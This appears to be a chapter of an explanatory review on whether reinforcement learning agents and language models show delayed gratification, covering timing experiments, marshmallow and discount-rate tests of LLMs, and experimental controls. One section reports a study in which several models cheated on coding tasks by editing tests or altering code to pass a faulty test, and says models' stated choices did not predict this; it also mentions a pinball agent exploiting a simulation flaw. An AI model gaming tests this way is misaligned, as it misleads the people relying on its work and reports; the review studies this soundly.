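In the experiments so far, the agent's reward depended directly on judging time. Pednekar, Khaluf and colleagues (2025), in *Modulation of temporal decision-making in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, made timing only one part of a cooking task. The agent put an onion in an oven, waited for the soup to cook, and delivered it for a reward of 1. Cooking took 7 to 10 steps, depending on the experiment, and the agent saw no sign that the soup was ready. It could try the oven early without penalty.

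Because of this, an agent could do well without keeping time. When the researchers removed the LSTM from the network, the agent tried the oven at every step until the soup came out. They therefore measured the "first oven check", which is when an agent began the unbroken series of attempts that ended with the soup. An agent that starts trying close to the end of the cooking time has probably learned something about how long cooking takes.

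The researchers trained one group of agents on cooking alone and another on cooking plus a second task. During the first four steps of cooking, the second group saw numbers and had to press a counter if the number was below 5 and wait otherwise. These agents first checked the oven later than the others did at all four cooking times, although they had time to get back to it before the soup was ready. People also wait too long when they have to produce an interval while doing something else.

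This similarity is weak evidence that agents and people keep time in the same way. The researchers trained only one agent for each combination of task and cooking time, so the differences could be partly due to chance in training. Agents with the number task also earned rewards from it, and they had to learn both tasks in the 100,000 steps that the other agents spent on cooking alone. They may have checked late because they had learned the cooking task less well. The LSTM's activity showed complex oscillations that restarted with each trial, but the researchers found no clear evidence of a timer.

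In August 2026, Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues used a larger set of kitchen tasks, *Chronocooked*, to compare a feedforward network (CNN) with two recurrent ones, an LSTM and a continuous-time network (CTRNN) modelled more closely on biology. They gave the recurrent networks 8, 125 or 256 memory units and trained each model four times per setting. With cooking times of 4 to 24 steps, the feedforward agents started trying the oven almost immediately. The recurrent agents with larger memories waited before trying it, and waited longer when cooking took longer.

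The researchers also counted how many different sequences of actions each agent used while waiting. They argue that a single fixed sequence suggests the agent times the wait by its movements, while many different sequences suggest it keeps time internally. The larger recurrent agents used many, but this does not prove that they keep time internally, because an agent could learn a different timing routine for each starting position.

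In another task, the agent had to deliver soup to one of two counters, depending on whether the soup had cooked for a short or long time. The oven showed when the soup was ready, so the agent had to judge only how much time had passed, not when to act. The table gives the share of training runs in which the agent learned to deliver soup at all, and the share of those runs in which it also learned to use cooking time to choose the counter.

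| Network and memory units | Delivered soup | Of these, judged time successfully |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, no memory | 100% | 8.3% |
| CTRNN, 8 | 16.7% | 100% |
| CTRNN, 125 | 85.4% | 75.0% |
| CTRNN, 256 | 97.9% | 93.8% |
| LSTM, 8 | 22.2% | 100% |
| LSTM, 125 | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM, 256 | 100% | 97.9% |

The feedforward agents delivered soup in every run but rarely learned to tell the two durations apart. This may be partly because an agent's position can track only a limited amount of time, and the kitchen had at most 15 squares while the long cooking time was up to 32 steps.

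A third task comes closest to a test of delayed gratification. The agent could take the soup out at any time, but got the full reward only near the right moment and a smaller one if it was too early or too late. As in delay maintenance, the smaller reward was available throughout the wait. Both the recurrent and the feedforward agents learned this task when the researchers allowed some margin of error. Since the feedforward agents had no memory and the oven gave no sign of the time, they probably used their own movements as a clock. Passing such a test therefore does not show that an agent has an internal sense of the delay. When the researchers removed the margin, only one feedforward run succeeded, the LSTM agents still managed at least one cooking time, and the CTRNN agents failed.

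*Chronocooked* also weakens the comparison with human timing, because none of the models fully reproduced the way people's errors grow in proportion to the interval they are timing. Pednekar and colleagues did not analyse the networks' internal activity, so they inferred from behaviour alone how the agents kept time.

### Planning in a foraging agent

An agent can track how much time has passed without expecting anything at the end of it. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of planning, which would be closer to anticipating a reward. Their agents were placed in ForageWorld, a 96-by-96 grid, and could see only the nearest 9 by 11 squares. They had to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and they earned reward for keeping health, food, water and energy above half their maximum. Food patches ran out temporarily, so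 an agent had to move on and come back later. The agents had a recurrent network but no world model (a component trained to predict how the environment will change).

In each new arena, the agents first explored in widening loops and then travelled more directly between patches they had found. The researchers fitted a statistical model to 7,978 choices that five agents made about which patch to revisit. The agents preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows, which were their food. They also tended to avoid patches where they had met more predators. Agents without memory survived much less time. These results are good evidence that the agents used past experience to choose where to go, although the factors in the model explained only a modest part of the choices.

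The researchers then fitted a linear formula that used the network's activity at one moment to estimate the agent's position a given number of steps earlier or later. The estimates were better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps in both directions. In a post also titled *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call this "a strong indicator of planning".

However, we can often predict where something will be even if it has no plan, as when we estimate a train's future location from its position, speed and route. The researchers compared their estimates with a baseline that used only how far the agent moved on average. A stricter baseline would use the agent's current position and direction of travel. If the network's activity still gave better estimates, that would be stronger evidence that it contained information about where the agent would turn next.

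The position signal also depended on training the agents to report their position relative to their starting point, in addition to earning reward. When the researchers dropped this requirement, the decoder did no better than chance. The agents then did worse in large arenas, but their movement patterns changed little. A decodable position signal probably helped the agents, though they could apparently explore and revisit patches without one.

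The study is only indirect evidence about delayed gratification. It decoded where an agent would be, not what reward the agent expected there, and the agents never faced a set choice between a small reward now and a larger one later. Their preference for patches with more cows could reflect anticipation of a better meal or a learned tendency to return to places where food had been plentiful.

### Whether the agent uses the signal

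Examining an agent's network can rule out some explanations that its behaviour leaves open. If the network's activity keeps changing over time while the scene and the agent's position stay the same, the agent has a source of timing information besides outside cues and its own movements. If the network has no memory, the agent can't be storing a count. Neither finding would settle the dispute between cognitivists and behaviourists over waiting animals, because a learned response can include a timer.

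But the agent may not use a signal that researchers can decode. A car's odometer shows how far the car has gone, but changing the reading does not move the car. Activity that tracks time could likewise be a by-product of the network's other computations.

Researchers can test whether an agent uses an internal signal by changing the signal and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes such a test on an agent that solves puzzles by pushing boxes onto targets. The researchers trained probes, which are simple models that predict a particular feature from a network's activity. One probe predicted which way the agent would move when it next left a given square. The researchers then edited the activity so that the probe predicted a different move, and measured how often the agent's action changed to match.

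The same method would work on an agent that seems to count its way through a delay. Suppose it normally acts after 50 steps. At step 20, researchers could set the counting signal to the value it usually has at step 35. If the agent relies on the signal, it should act about 15 steps early. If it acts at the usual time, it is probably using something else. A larger edit should shift the response by a correspondingly larger amount. Edits of the same size to unrelated activity should not shift the response. If they do, the original edit may merely have disrupted the network.

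An edit could also test whether an agent waits because it expects a particular reward. The agent in the earlier example should give up 1 unit now for 3 units after 90 steps, but not for 2. Researchers could look for activity that reflects the size of the later reward and change it from the value for 3 units to the value for 2, without changing the actual rewards. If the agent then took the small reward, its waiting would have depended on the reward it expected, and not just on a habit of passing up the small one.

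Deverett, Kabir, Simmons-Edler and their colleagues do not report edits of this kind. Kabir and colleagues did remove the second layer of their agent's memory, but they then retrained the agent without it and found that it learned less well. This shows that the layer helps the agent learn, but does not show what a finished agent does with the signal.

An edit that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because the network may hold the same information in several places and the edit may have changed only one copy. The Sokoban researchers report that on difficult puzzles, only their own method of editing had any effect on the agent's actions. An edit that changes the wait in the predicted way is still good evidence that the agent uses the signal.

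## Delay tests given to language models in text

The agents in the previous experiments had to discover the larger reward by trial and error, but a language model can read about it. The experimenter writes out the rewards and the delay, and the model replies with its choice.

A language model that takes a delay test in text does not receive the marshmallow or money it chooses. It does not wait either, because the experimenter only writes that 15 minutes have passed. The model can take earlier parts of the conversation into account, but its network normally stays fixed, so it does not gradually learn from the results of its choices. It has also probably encountered the marshmallow test in training, since accounts of the experiment are common in the kind of text that developers use.

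Many language models are trained partly by reinforcement learning. After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly reward it for answers that people prefer or that pass automatic checks. The marshmallows in a prompt are not rewards of this kind, so researchers cannot use the discount factor from training to calculate how long the model should wait for a second marshmallow.

### Playing a child

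In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, Coletta and colleagues had GPT-4 play Janice, a child of a given age, who could have one candy now or two after a delay. They wanted artificial data on human behaviour to train other agents, because real data are expensive to collect. They collected ten replies for each age and delay.

| Janice's age | Waited 15 minutes | Waited 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
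| 2 | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent that earned reward for each candy always learned to wait unless the researchers lowered its discount factor to 0.3. They pointed out that nobody knows which discount factor corresponds to a two-year-old, whereas they can state the age in a prompt.

Coletta and colleagues consider the results consistent with the Stanford experiments, but the match is loose. Many of the Stanford children gave up within minutes when they could see the treats, and a five-year-old who waits two hours every time is hard to believe. GPT-4 seems to have reproduced a general idea of what children can do at each age, without the variation among real children.

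### Familiarity with the test

*Machine Psychology* (2023) warns that many studies give language models published psychology tasks without changing the wording, so a model may only be reproducing text from its training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could recall the questions, score responses to them, and adjust their own answers to reach a target score. The study did not cover delay tests, but the marshmallow test is famous enough to raise the same concern.

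Coletta and colleagues checked for memorisation by changing the prompt. When they replaced the two later candies with two bitter melons, or extended the delay to two years, GPT-4 had the five-year-old Janice take one candy immediately. This suggests that GPT-4 was doing more than repeating the known result. It did worse with other changes. It had Janice wait two months for a second candy, and when the prompt said she disliked bitter food, it still had her wait two hours for a second bitter melon. These are individual replies, so they do not show how often GPT-4 would respond in each way.

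Memorisation is a drawback in a test of patience, since a model may wait only because the story in its training data praises children who wait. The researchers did not see it that way, because they wanted GPT-4 to behave like people.

### A 20-step test of eight models

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung ran a much larger test in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*. At each of 20 steps, the prompt stated how many minutes had passed, and the model had to answer "I eat the marshmallow" or "I wait". Eating earned 1 point and ended the run, while waiting through all 20 steps earned 2 points.

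The researchers varied four features of the prompt:

- the age of the character the model played (child, adult, senior or none given)
- the character's feeling about marshmallows (craving, liking, neutral or none given)
- whether the model had to put questions to itself before answering, or only could
- whether it saw what other agents had chosen

These features combine into 64 conditions. The researchers tested eight models in all of them, for a total of 84,540 runs. The models included Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and all eight are older or smaller than the strongest models of late 2026.

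Bogdanov and colleagues report in a table that the model ate the marshmallow in 17.6% of runs, but their counts, 14,025 out of 84,540, give 16.6%. The higher figure is probably an average over combinations of model and condition, with each weighted equally regardless of its number of runs.

To analyse when the runs ended, they used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It suits this test because it can handle runs that reach the 20-step limit, which show only that the model would wait at least that long. They estimated the survival curve, which is the share of runs still going after each step, and the hazard, which is the share of those runs that end at the next step. If 6 of 100 runs end at the first step, the hazard is 6% and the survival curve falls to 94%. If 2 of the remaining 94 end at the second step, the hazard is 2.1% and the curve falls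 to 92%.

In the experiment, the models ate the marshmallow at the first opportunity in 6.2% of runs. After that, the hazard (the chance that a model still waiting would eat it at the next step) was low, though it rose again in the last few steps for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. GPT-4o-mini hardly ever ate the marshmallow and accounted for only 15 of the early endings analysed, compared with 4,545 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

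To estimate the effect of each feature of the prompt, the researchers fitted a hazard model:

log(h / (1 − h)) = α_t + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here h is the hazard at step t, α_t is a baseline for that step, and each x records whether the run had a particular feature. Raising e to the β gives an odds ratio, the number by which that feature multiplies the odds of eating at any step. The odds ratio for playing a child instead of an adult was 8.65. If a model playing an adult had a constant hazard of 1%, playing a child would raise it to about 8%, and the share of runs lasting all 20 steps would fall from 82% to 19%.

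*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, a workshop paper by the same researchers, reports the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone. The model ate the marshmallow in 24.1% of 19,200 runs, and in about half of those runs it did so at the first opportunity.

| Comparison | Odds ratio, eight models | Odds ratio, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
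| Child, compared with adult | 8.65 | 66.3 |
| Senior, compared with adult | 5.60 | 7.55 |
| Liking marshmallows, compared with craving them | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Neutral feeling, compared with craving | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Self-questioning required, compared with optional | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| Other agents hidden, compared with visible | 0.99 (not significant) | 0.78 |

The workshop paper adds that seeing other agents' choices made this model more likely to eat, an effect that disappeared when the researchers pooled all eight models. It also shows a larger effect from requiring the model to question itself, which the researchers had expected to help it wait. They suggest that the questions drew attention to the temptation. The two papers are probably not independent, because the workshop paper reports almost the same number of early endings as the larger study does for this model.

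In both papers, the models waited until the end in nearly every run when the researchers left out the character's age and feelings, so the character descriptions caused most of the early eating. A prompt that describes a child who craves sweets gives the model a reason to eat the marshmallow, and a model that eats it may simply be playing the role well.

### The reasons models give for eating

Bogdanov and colleagues also studied what the models wrote just before eating the marshmallow. They used another language model to sort 13,780 of these explanations into seven categories, and checked a sample of 200 themselves. Their agreement with the model was high (kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

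Overall, 37.4% of the explanations expressed an impulse or craving and 34.4% weighed costs and benefits. The share expressing an impulse or craving was 53.8% when models played a child and 18.7% when they played a senior. The share weighing costs and benefits was 11.6% for a child and 63.8% for a senior.

The explanations also changed over time, with impulse falling from 42.6% of them in the first few steps to 16.0% in the last few, when fatigue rose to 19.7%. Bogdanov and colleagues doubt that anything in the models was running out. They think the models most likely learned how people write about self-control, although the task may also have made certain explanations more natural at certain times.

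Some explanations contradicted themselves by supporting both waiting and eating. This happened in 0.43% of the explanations with the fewest reasoning words, such as "because", "if" and "but", and in 1.89% of those with the most. Bogdanov and colleagues conclude that elaborate reasoning is not a sign of reliability.

This result is very weak evidence for that claim, though the claim may be true. The correlation between reasoning words and contradiction was only 0.04, so one accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in the other. It was statistically significant only because the sample was so large. The measure of contradiction may also have produced part of the correlation, because an explanation such as "I should wait, but I'll eat it now" counts as contradictory and its "but" counts as a reasoning word. The comparison also covers only runs in which the model ate the marshmallow, so it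 cannot show whether models that reason more are less likely to wait.

### Discount rates from money choices

Other researchers have asked language models about money. The Kirby Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which psychologists published in 1999, contains 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. The answers give an estimate of k, the steepness of hyperbolic discounting. Each choice has a value of k at which the two sums are worth the same. This value is 0.00016 per day for $54 today or $55 in 117 days, so even a fairly patient person may take the $54, whereas only a very impatient person would take $11 today over $30 in a week, where the value is 0.25. The estimate is the k that fits the most answers.

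*Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025) found a moderate correlation (0.57) between how often people chose the later sum on the questionnaire and their score on another test of willingness to wait.

*Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found that GPT's choices implied a yearly discount rate of roughly 200%, so a dollar a year away was worth about 33 cents. The rate was somewhat higher in languages that require a future tense.

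Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave the Kirby questionnaire to seven recent models, 30 times in each of five conditions. To guard against memorised answers, they multiplied all the sums of money by 1.3 in half of the runs, which leaves k for each choice unchanged. Without pressure, the models were patient, with median values of k between 0.0003 and 0.006. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, likewise found values below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people.

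However, the models' k changed greatly with the situation. When Ozer and Nti told a model in a new conversation to think it was under pressure, k rose 2.8-fold on average. When they used the same sentence after the model had answered the questionnaire once, k rose 12.6-fold. If k starts at 0.002, a promise of $100 in 30 days is worth $94 now. A 2.8-fold increase in k lowers this to $86, and a 12.6-fold increase lowers it to $57.

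Ozer and Nti think that a model treats a repeated question as a request for a different answer. They conclude that k in these models is more like a temporary state than a stable trait. In people, k is fairly stable over a year, but people might also change their answers if an experimenter told them to imagine being under pressure, so the comparison is not direct. They also tried a story about repeated failure that never used the word "pressure". It raised k only 1.4-fold, and the effect disappeared when they excluded questionnaires on which the model had given the same letter for every answer.

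A value of k is meaningful only if the later sum becomes more attractive as it grows and less attractive as the delay lengthens. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) did not find this pattern in most of the models it tested, including several that reason at length before answering. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a related problem in Qwen3-4B, a small model. They offered it $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years. The larger sum would arrive too late, but the model chose it about half the time, depending mainly on which option was presented first. Only some of the leading commercial models chose correctly in at least 95% of cases.

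Rios-Sialer and colleagues also made Qwen3-4B favour long-term answers by editing its internal activity, which raised the relative odds of those answers about 3.4-fold. The model therefore seems to contain a signal that affects such choices, but does not use it consistently.

Familiarity with economic theory may also affect a model's answers. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), one model switched to the later payment when the earlier one fell from 20 cents to 16. When asked why, it described "a common pattern in intertemporal choice" and mentioned hyperbolic discounting. A model could therefore produce a human-looking k by following economists' descriptions of how people discount.

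### Discount rates and reward hacking

In people, steep discounting is linked to drug use and, less directly, to crime. Ozer and Nti tested whether steep discounting in language models is similarly linked to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. They gave the models 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five tests. One of the tests contradicted the specification, so an honest solution could not pass all five. They counted a model as cheating if it edited the tests or changed its program to pass the faulty one.

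Ozer and Nti do not report whether k predicted cheating, but their results allow a rough comparison between models whose k rose under pressure in a new conversation and those whose k did not.

| Model | k rose under pressure | Cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 65% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Yes | 69% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Yes | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No | 0% |
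| Kimi K3 | No | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 86% |

The table shows no clear relationship, though seven models are too few to rule one out. What models said about cheating also poorly predicted whether they cheated. In 200 written dilemmas, GPT-5.6 Sol never chose an improper shortcut, yet it cheated in 86% of its attempts at the programming tasks. Similarly, a model's written choice between two imaginary rewards in a delay test may not predict what it does during real work.

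The original instructions told the models to follow the specification, but also said that passing all the tests was the condition for acceptance. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests, none of the models cheated in 280 attempts. Much of the cheating may therefore reflect how each model resolved the conflict between the instructions, which has little to do with preferring an early reward.

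### Patience, obedience or role-play

A model may wait because the prompt seems to ask it to. In *The Pushback Paradox*, Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026) tested this with a 15-step marshmallow task in which the user's instructions conflicted with the payoffs. In one version, waiting earned two marshmallows and taking earned one, but the user told the model to take. In the other, taking earned one marshmallow for every remaining step and waiting to the end earned three, but the user told the model to wait. They ran each version 20 times with 12 models.

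Seven models mostly followed the instruction in both versions. In nearly all of these runs, their first explanation mentioned the instruction. Researchers using only the second version could have mistaken this obedience for exceptional patience.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini mostly chose the higher payoff whatever the user told them. In the second version, each took the marshmallow in 19 of 20 runs. This is good evidence that they were not simply repeating the original experiment's lesson, which is to wait. Claude Opus 4.6 often described the instruction as a test or an attempt at manipulation, so it was not treating the task as an ordinary choice.

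Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 waited in every run of both versions. Bühler and colleagues interpret this as the models refusing a harmful instruction while accepting an instruction to hold back. A model that always waits in marshmallow tasks would give the same results. The researchers could distinguish between these explanations by running both versions without any instruction.

A low score can also come from misunderstanding the task. In 13 of its runs in the second version, Qwen3-30B-A3B waited for 14 steps and then took the marshmallow at the last step. Its stated reason was that it had waited for the whole session.

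Role-play explains much of the impatience in the other studies. Besides the effect of characters on waiting, Ozer and Nti found that models chose an improper shortcut in 1 of 700 dilemmas when answering as themselves, but in 64 of 700 when the prompt told them to assume human impulses. Bogdanov and colleagues accept that differences between characters may reflect goals set by the prompt rather than traits of the model. They present their task as a test of consistency and make no claim about human psychology. Ozer and Nti similarly call k a "behavioral analogue of impulsivity" and do not claim it measures self-control in the psychological sense.

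These tests are therefore better evidence of instruction-following and role-play than of patience. When given no character to play and no instruction to eat, the models tested by Bogdanov and colleagues nearly always waited, but they lost nothing by waiting. They only had to identify two marshmallows as more than one and repeat the same answer for 20 steps. A more demanding test would make waiting interfere with another goal, for example by using up steps the model needs for a different task. It could also give the model's choice a real effect. Bühler and colleagues note that their models only wrote "take" or "wait", and might choose differently if taking meant using a tool that did something.

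## From waiting behaviour to a claim of competence

Someone who claims that an agent can delay gratification is predicting how it would behave in many situations, including untested ones. A single long wait is consistent with this claim, but also with several less impressive explanations. *Machine Psychology* describes how experimental psychologists choose among such explanations. They work out how a subject with a certain ability should behave differently in an experiment from a subject without it, and then run the experiment.

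A subject may behave as predicted for a reason unrelated to the ability, so experimenters add controls, which are conditions where that reason would produce different behaviour. A subject may also have the ability without showing it, as when people who know a language well make grammatical mistakes in conversation.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Psychologists speak of a Clever Hans effect when a subject succeeds by using a cue the experimenter overlooked. Hans was a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but was responding to small, unintended movements by his questioners. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar effect in a program that had learned to label photographs.

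The program recognised horses very accurately in a standard collection of 9,963 pictures. The researchers traced its answers back to the pixels that contributed most to them. In some horse pictures these pixels were in the lower left corner rather than on the horse. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag there naming their source. When the researchers cut out the tag, the program's confidence that the picture showed a horse fell sharply. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the program's answer changed from car to horse.

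A deep neural network trained on the same pictures relied on the horse and rider, and cutting out the tag hardly affected it. But it used a different shortcut to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had padded the edges of pictures to make them square, and the network relied on this padding, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. The researchers missed this when they inspected the results by eye, and found it only with an automated search for groups of similar decisions.

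Accuracy on new pictures revealed neither shortcut, because the test pictures came from the same collection and had the same tags and blue edges. Held-out delay tests can have the same weakness. If the better food is always yellow, in both training and the test, an agent that simply prefers yellow will pass. Researchers therefore have to think of the regularities an agent might be using and remove them from the test.

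Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined an agent that played a pinball video game better than people do. It ignored the flippers and nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. A real pinball machine would probably have ended the game after a few such nudges. An agent in a delay test might similarly exploit a flaw in the simulation, for instance by climbing the pillar that holds the better food instead of waiting for it to sink.

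### Morgan's canon and its critics

The best-known rule for interpreting animal behaviour is Morgan's canon. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan argued in 1894 that we should never attribute an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. By this rule, we should attribute an agent's waiting to a learned habit rather than to anticipation whenever a habit is enough to explain it.

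Most people who defend the canon today argue that simpler explanations are better. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that this argument depends on what one counts as simple. The explanation with the fewest mental processes may require the most evolutionary changes. Since chimpanzees and people are close relatives, it could be simpler to suppose that they share a way of learning about causes than to suppose that only people have it. Morgan himself wrote that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth".

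Many philosophers want to limit the canon or drop it. In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick lists several critiques and observes that the canon still strongly influences research into animal minds. One common complaint is that it guards only against crediting an animal with an ability it lacks. A researcher who always chooses the lower faculty will never make that mistake, but may often deny an animal an ability it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* argues that researchers should worry equally about both errors.

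The evolutionary argument does not apply to artificial agents, which share no ancestors with us. But the Open Encyclopedia describes a narrower use of the canon that suits them well. If we already know that a subject has some simple capacity, we should rule out an explanation based on it before inferring anything more sophisticated. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to repeat actions that led to reward, so a learned habit is always a possible explanation. Researchers should therefore test for habit first, but they can't assume that the agent has only a habit. If both explanations fit the results equally well, they need a better experiment.

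### Fair comparisons between machines and people

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) is about the opposite mistake, denying a machine an ability because it failed a badly chosen test. Firestone draws on research with infants, who drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall. This could mean that they know nothing about gravity or merely that they have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore showed them scenes that required no handling, and the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support.

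Firestone recommends similar adjustments when researchers compare people with machines. He suggests putting human limits on the machine, putting the machine's limits on people, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. Researchers used the second approach to study image classifiers that had confidently labelled patterns that look meaningless to people as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The classifiers could only choose from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

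All three adjustments matter in a delay test. Suppose an agent chooses an action 60 times a second and takes the small reward by mistake once in 10,000 choices. A 15-minute wait involves 54,000 choices, so the agent would reach the end in fewer than 1% of trials. If it chose only once a second, it would reach the end in about 91%. The agent is equally patient in both cases, and a child taking the same test decides far less often than 60 times a second whether to ring the bell.

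Researchers could test people under the machine's limits by giving them the agent's blurred view of the arena and no explanation of the rule. Some adults would probably take the small reward for many trials before discovering that a better one was coming. The reward also needs to suit the subject, so children get sweets and trained agents get the kind of reward they learned to collect.

Critics of machines also tend to overestimate people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring a nonhuman against an inflated idea of human ability. Voudouris and colleagues tested children in the Animal-AI Environment partly to avoid this. Tasks that are easy with real objects could become much harder on a screen because of unfamiliar controls, reaction times or the look of the objects. The children did poorly on a delay task, which suggests that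 testing them was a sensible precaution.

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is widespread. In the study, 117 people answered questions from nine benchmarks of common sense and social understanding, and they agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On a benchmark about whether remarks were supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing, so a machine that answered exactly as people do would have failed. Disagreement is more likely on subjective questions like these than in a task about food. But the general recommendation to measure how people do also applies to delay tests, where researchers can give people the same task.

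Testing under fair conditions can also confirm a difference between people and machines. In Firestone's example, people easily judge whether two shapes are the same, but nine feedforward neural networks, which have no feedback connections, performed at or near chance. Firestone found no difference in testing conditions that could account for this. A year later, however, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) concluded from their own study of visual reasoning, in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, that such tasks may not require feedback connections. The failure of several networks shows that those networks, trained in that way, did not solve the task, but it is much weaker evidence that no similar network could.

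### One protocol worked through

Suppose researchers want to know why an agent waits. They build a walled arena with small food worth 1 unit on the floor and better food worth 3 units on a pillar. The pillar sinks at a constant, visible speed, so its height shows how long the delay will be. Taking either food ends the trial. The trial has no time penalty and the agent's discount factor is 0.99, so by the waiting rule it should wait up to 109 steps.

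In training, the delays are 20, 40, 60 or 200 steps. The longest is there so that the agent has met a wait that is not worth it. The agent has also met transparent walls in other tasks, but never in this one. After training, it reliably gets the better food when the delay is 40 steps. Four explanations come to mind:

- It has learned a fixed routine, which is to stand still for 60 steps and then go to the pillar.
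- It is slow, and takes about 70 steps to reach any food.
- It has never discovered that the small food is worth anything.
- It anticipates the better food and weighs its value against the delay.

The researchers then test the agent in five conditions, with no further training. The first is the standard 40-step delay. In the second, a transparent wall keeps the better food visible but permanently out of reach, as in the control for the cuttlefish. In the third, the researchers make the rewards equal by replacing the better food with another piece of small food. The fourth uses delays of 80 and 150 steps, which the agent did not encounter in training. In the fifth, they change the colours of the floor, walls and pillar but leave the food unchanged.

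The table is an illustration. It contains predictions, not results.

| Condition | Fixed routine | Slowness | Small food never discovered | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard delay, 40 steps | Gets the better food | Gets the better food | Gets the better food | Gets the better food |
| Better food visible but unreachable | Goes towards the pillar at step 60 and gets nothing | Takes the small food at about step 70 | Gets nothing | Takes the small food at once |
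| Equal rewards | Goes to the pillar at step 60 | Takes a piece at about step 70 | Takes neither piece | Takes the near piece at once |
| New delays, 80 and 150 steps | Goes to the pillar at step 60 both times | Takes the small food at about step 70 both times | Waits both times | Waits 80 steps, but takes the small food at once when the delay is 150 |
| Changed appearance | May fail, if the routine depended on the old colours | Gets the better food | Gets the better food | Gets the better food |

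All four explanations predict success in the standard condition, which is the only one that many delay tests include. The condition with unreachable food is much more informative, provided the researchers record when the agent acts as well as what it gets. A slow agent and one that anticipates both get the small food, but the slow one takes 70 steps to do so. Slowness is a realistic possibility, since it let the untrained agent do well at the Flower game in *Superstition in the Network*.

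The new delays matter because the agent may have learned a routine more flexible than standing still for 60 steps, such as leaving the small food alone until the pillar is down. An agent with this routine would handle the 80-step delay perfectly and appear to anticipate the better food. At 150 steps, though, it would keep waiting for food whose discounted value is 0.66, less than the 1 unit it could have immediately. It would also wait when the rewards were equal.

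Failures in these conditions should be interpreted as carefully as successes. An agent that ignores the small food when the better food is out of reach may not have understood the transparent wall. Researchers could check this first with a task like the level in *Articulated Animal AI* where the agent must get around a transparent wall to reach food. An agent that fails after the colours change may have lost track of the pillar.

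*Articulated Animal AI* can randomly recolour the objects in a test to check whether success depends on their appearance. But colour also distinguishes the two kinds of food in that environment, so recolouring the food could remove the information the agent needs to decide. Even an agent with perfect foresight might then fail.

### Replication and separately trained agents

If the agent passes all five conditions, the result applies only to that agent. To learn whether this kind of training produces agents that anticipate, the researchers have to repeat the training with new seeds. Each separately trained agent then counts as one subject, like one cuttlefish or one child.

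Suppose that 9 out of 10 agents pass. The standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 99.7% for the share of all such agents that would pass. The lower limit is the share at which 9 or more successes out of 10 would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the share at which 9 or fewer successes would be equally rare. The result is therefore compatible with a training method that produces a failing agent nearly half the time.

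More trials with the same agent do not narrow this range. If one agent waits in 900 of 1,000 episodes, we can say with some confidence that it waits between 88% and 92% of the time. But it is still a sample of one when we draw conclusions about other agents, and the exact method gives an interval from 2.5% to 100% for one success out of one. The researchers would need 36 separately trained agents, all of which passed, to raise the lower limit above 90%.

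Seeds matter this much because they affect what the agent experiences. One agent may happen to wait long enough early in training to find the better food, while another never does. *GzDRL* (2026) shows the size of the effect in a robotics simulator designed to behave identically every time. The researchers trained five agents to hover using one seed and five more using five different seeds, with all other settings the same, and tested each agent at regular intervals on the same 20 episodes. The learning curves of the five agents with the same seed coincided, while those of the other five spread widely.

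Running the same program again with the same seed checks that the software works, but adds no evidence about the training method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that two runs need not match in every digit for a result to be reproducible. Others must be able to trace how the researchers got the result, the researchers must have measured the variation between runs, and the conclusion must not depend on one seed.

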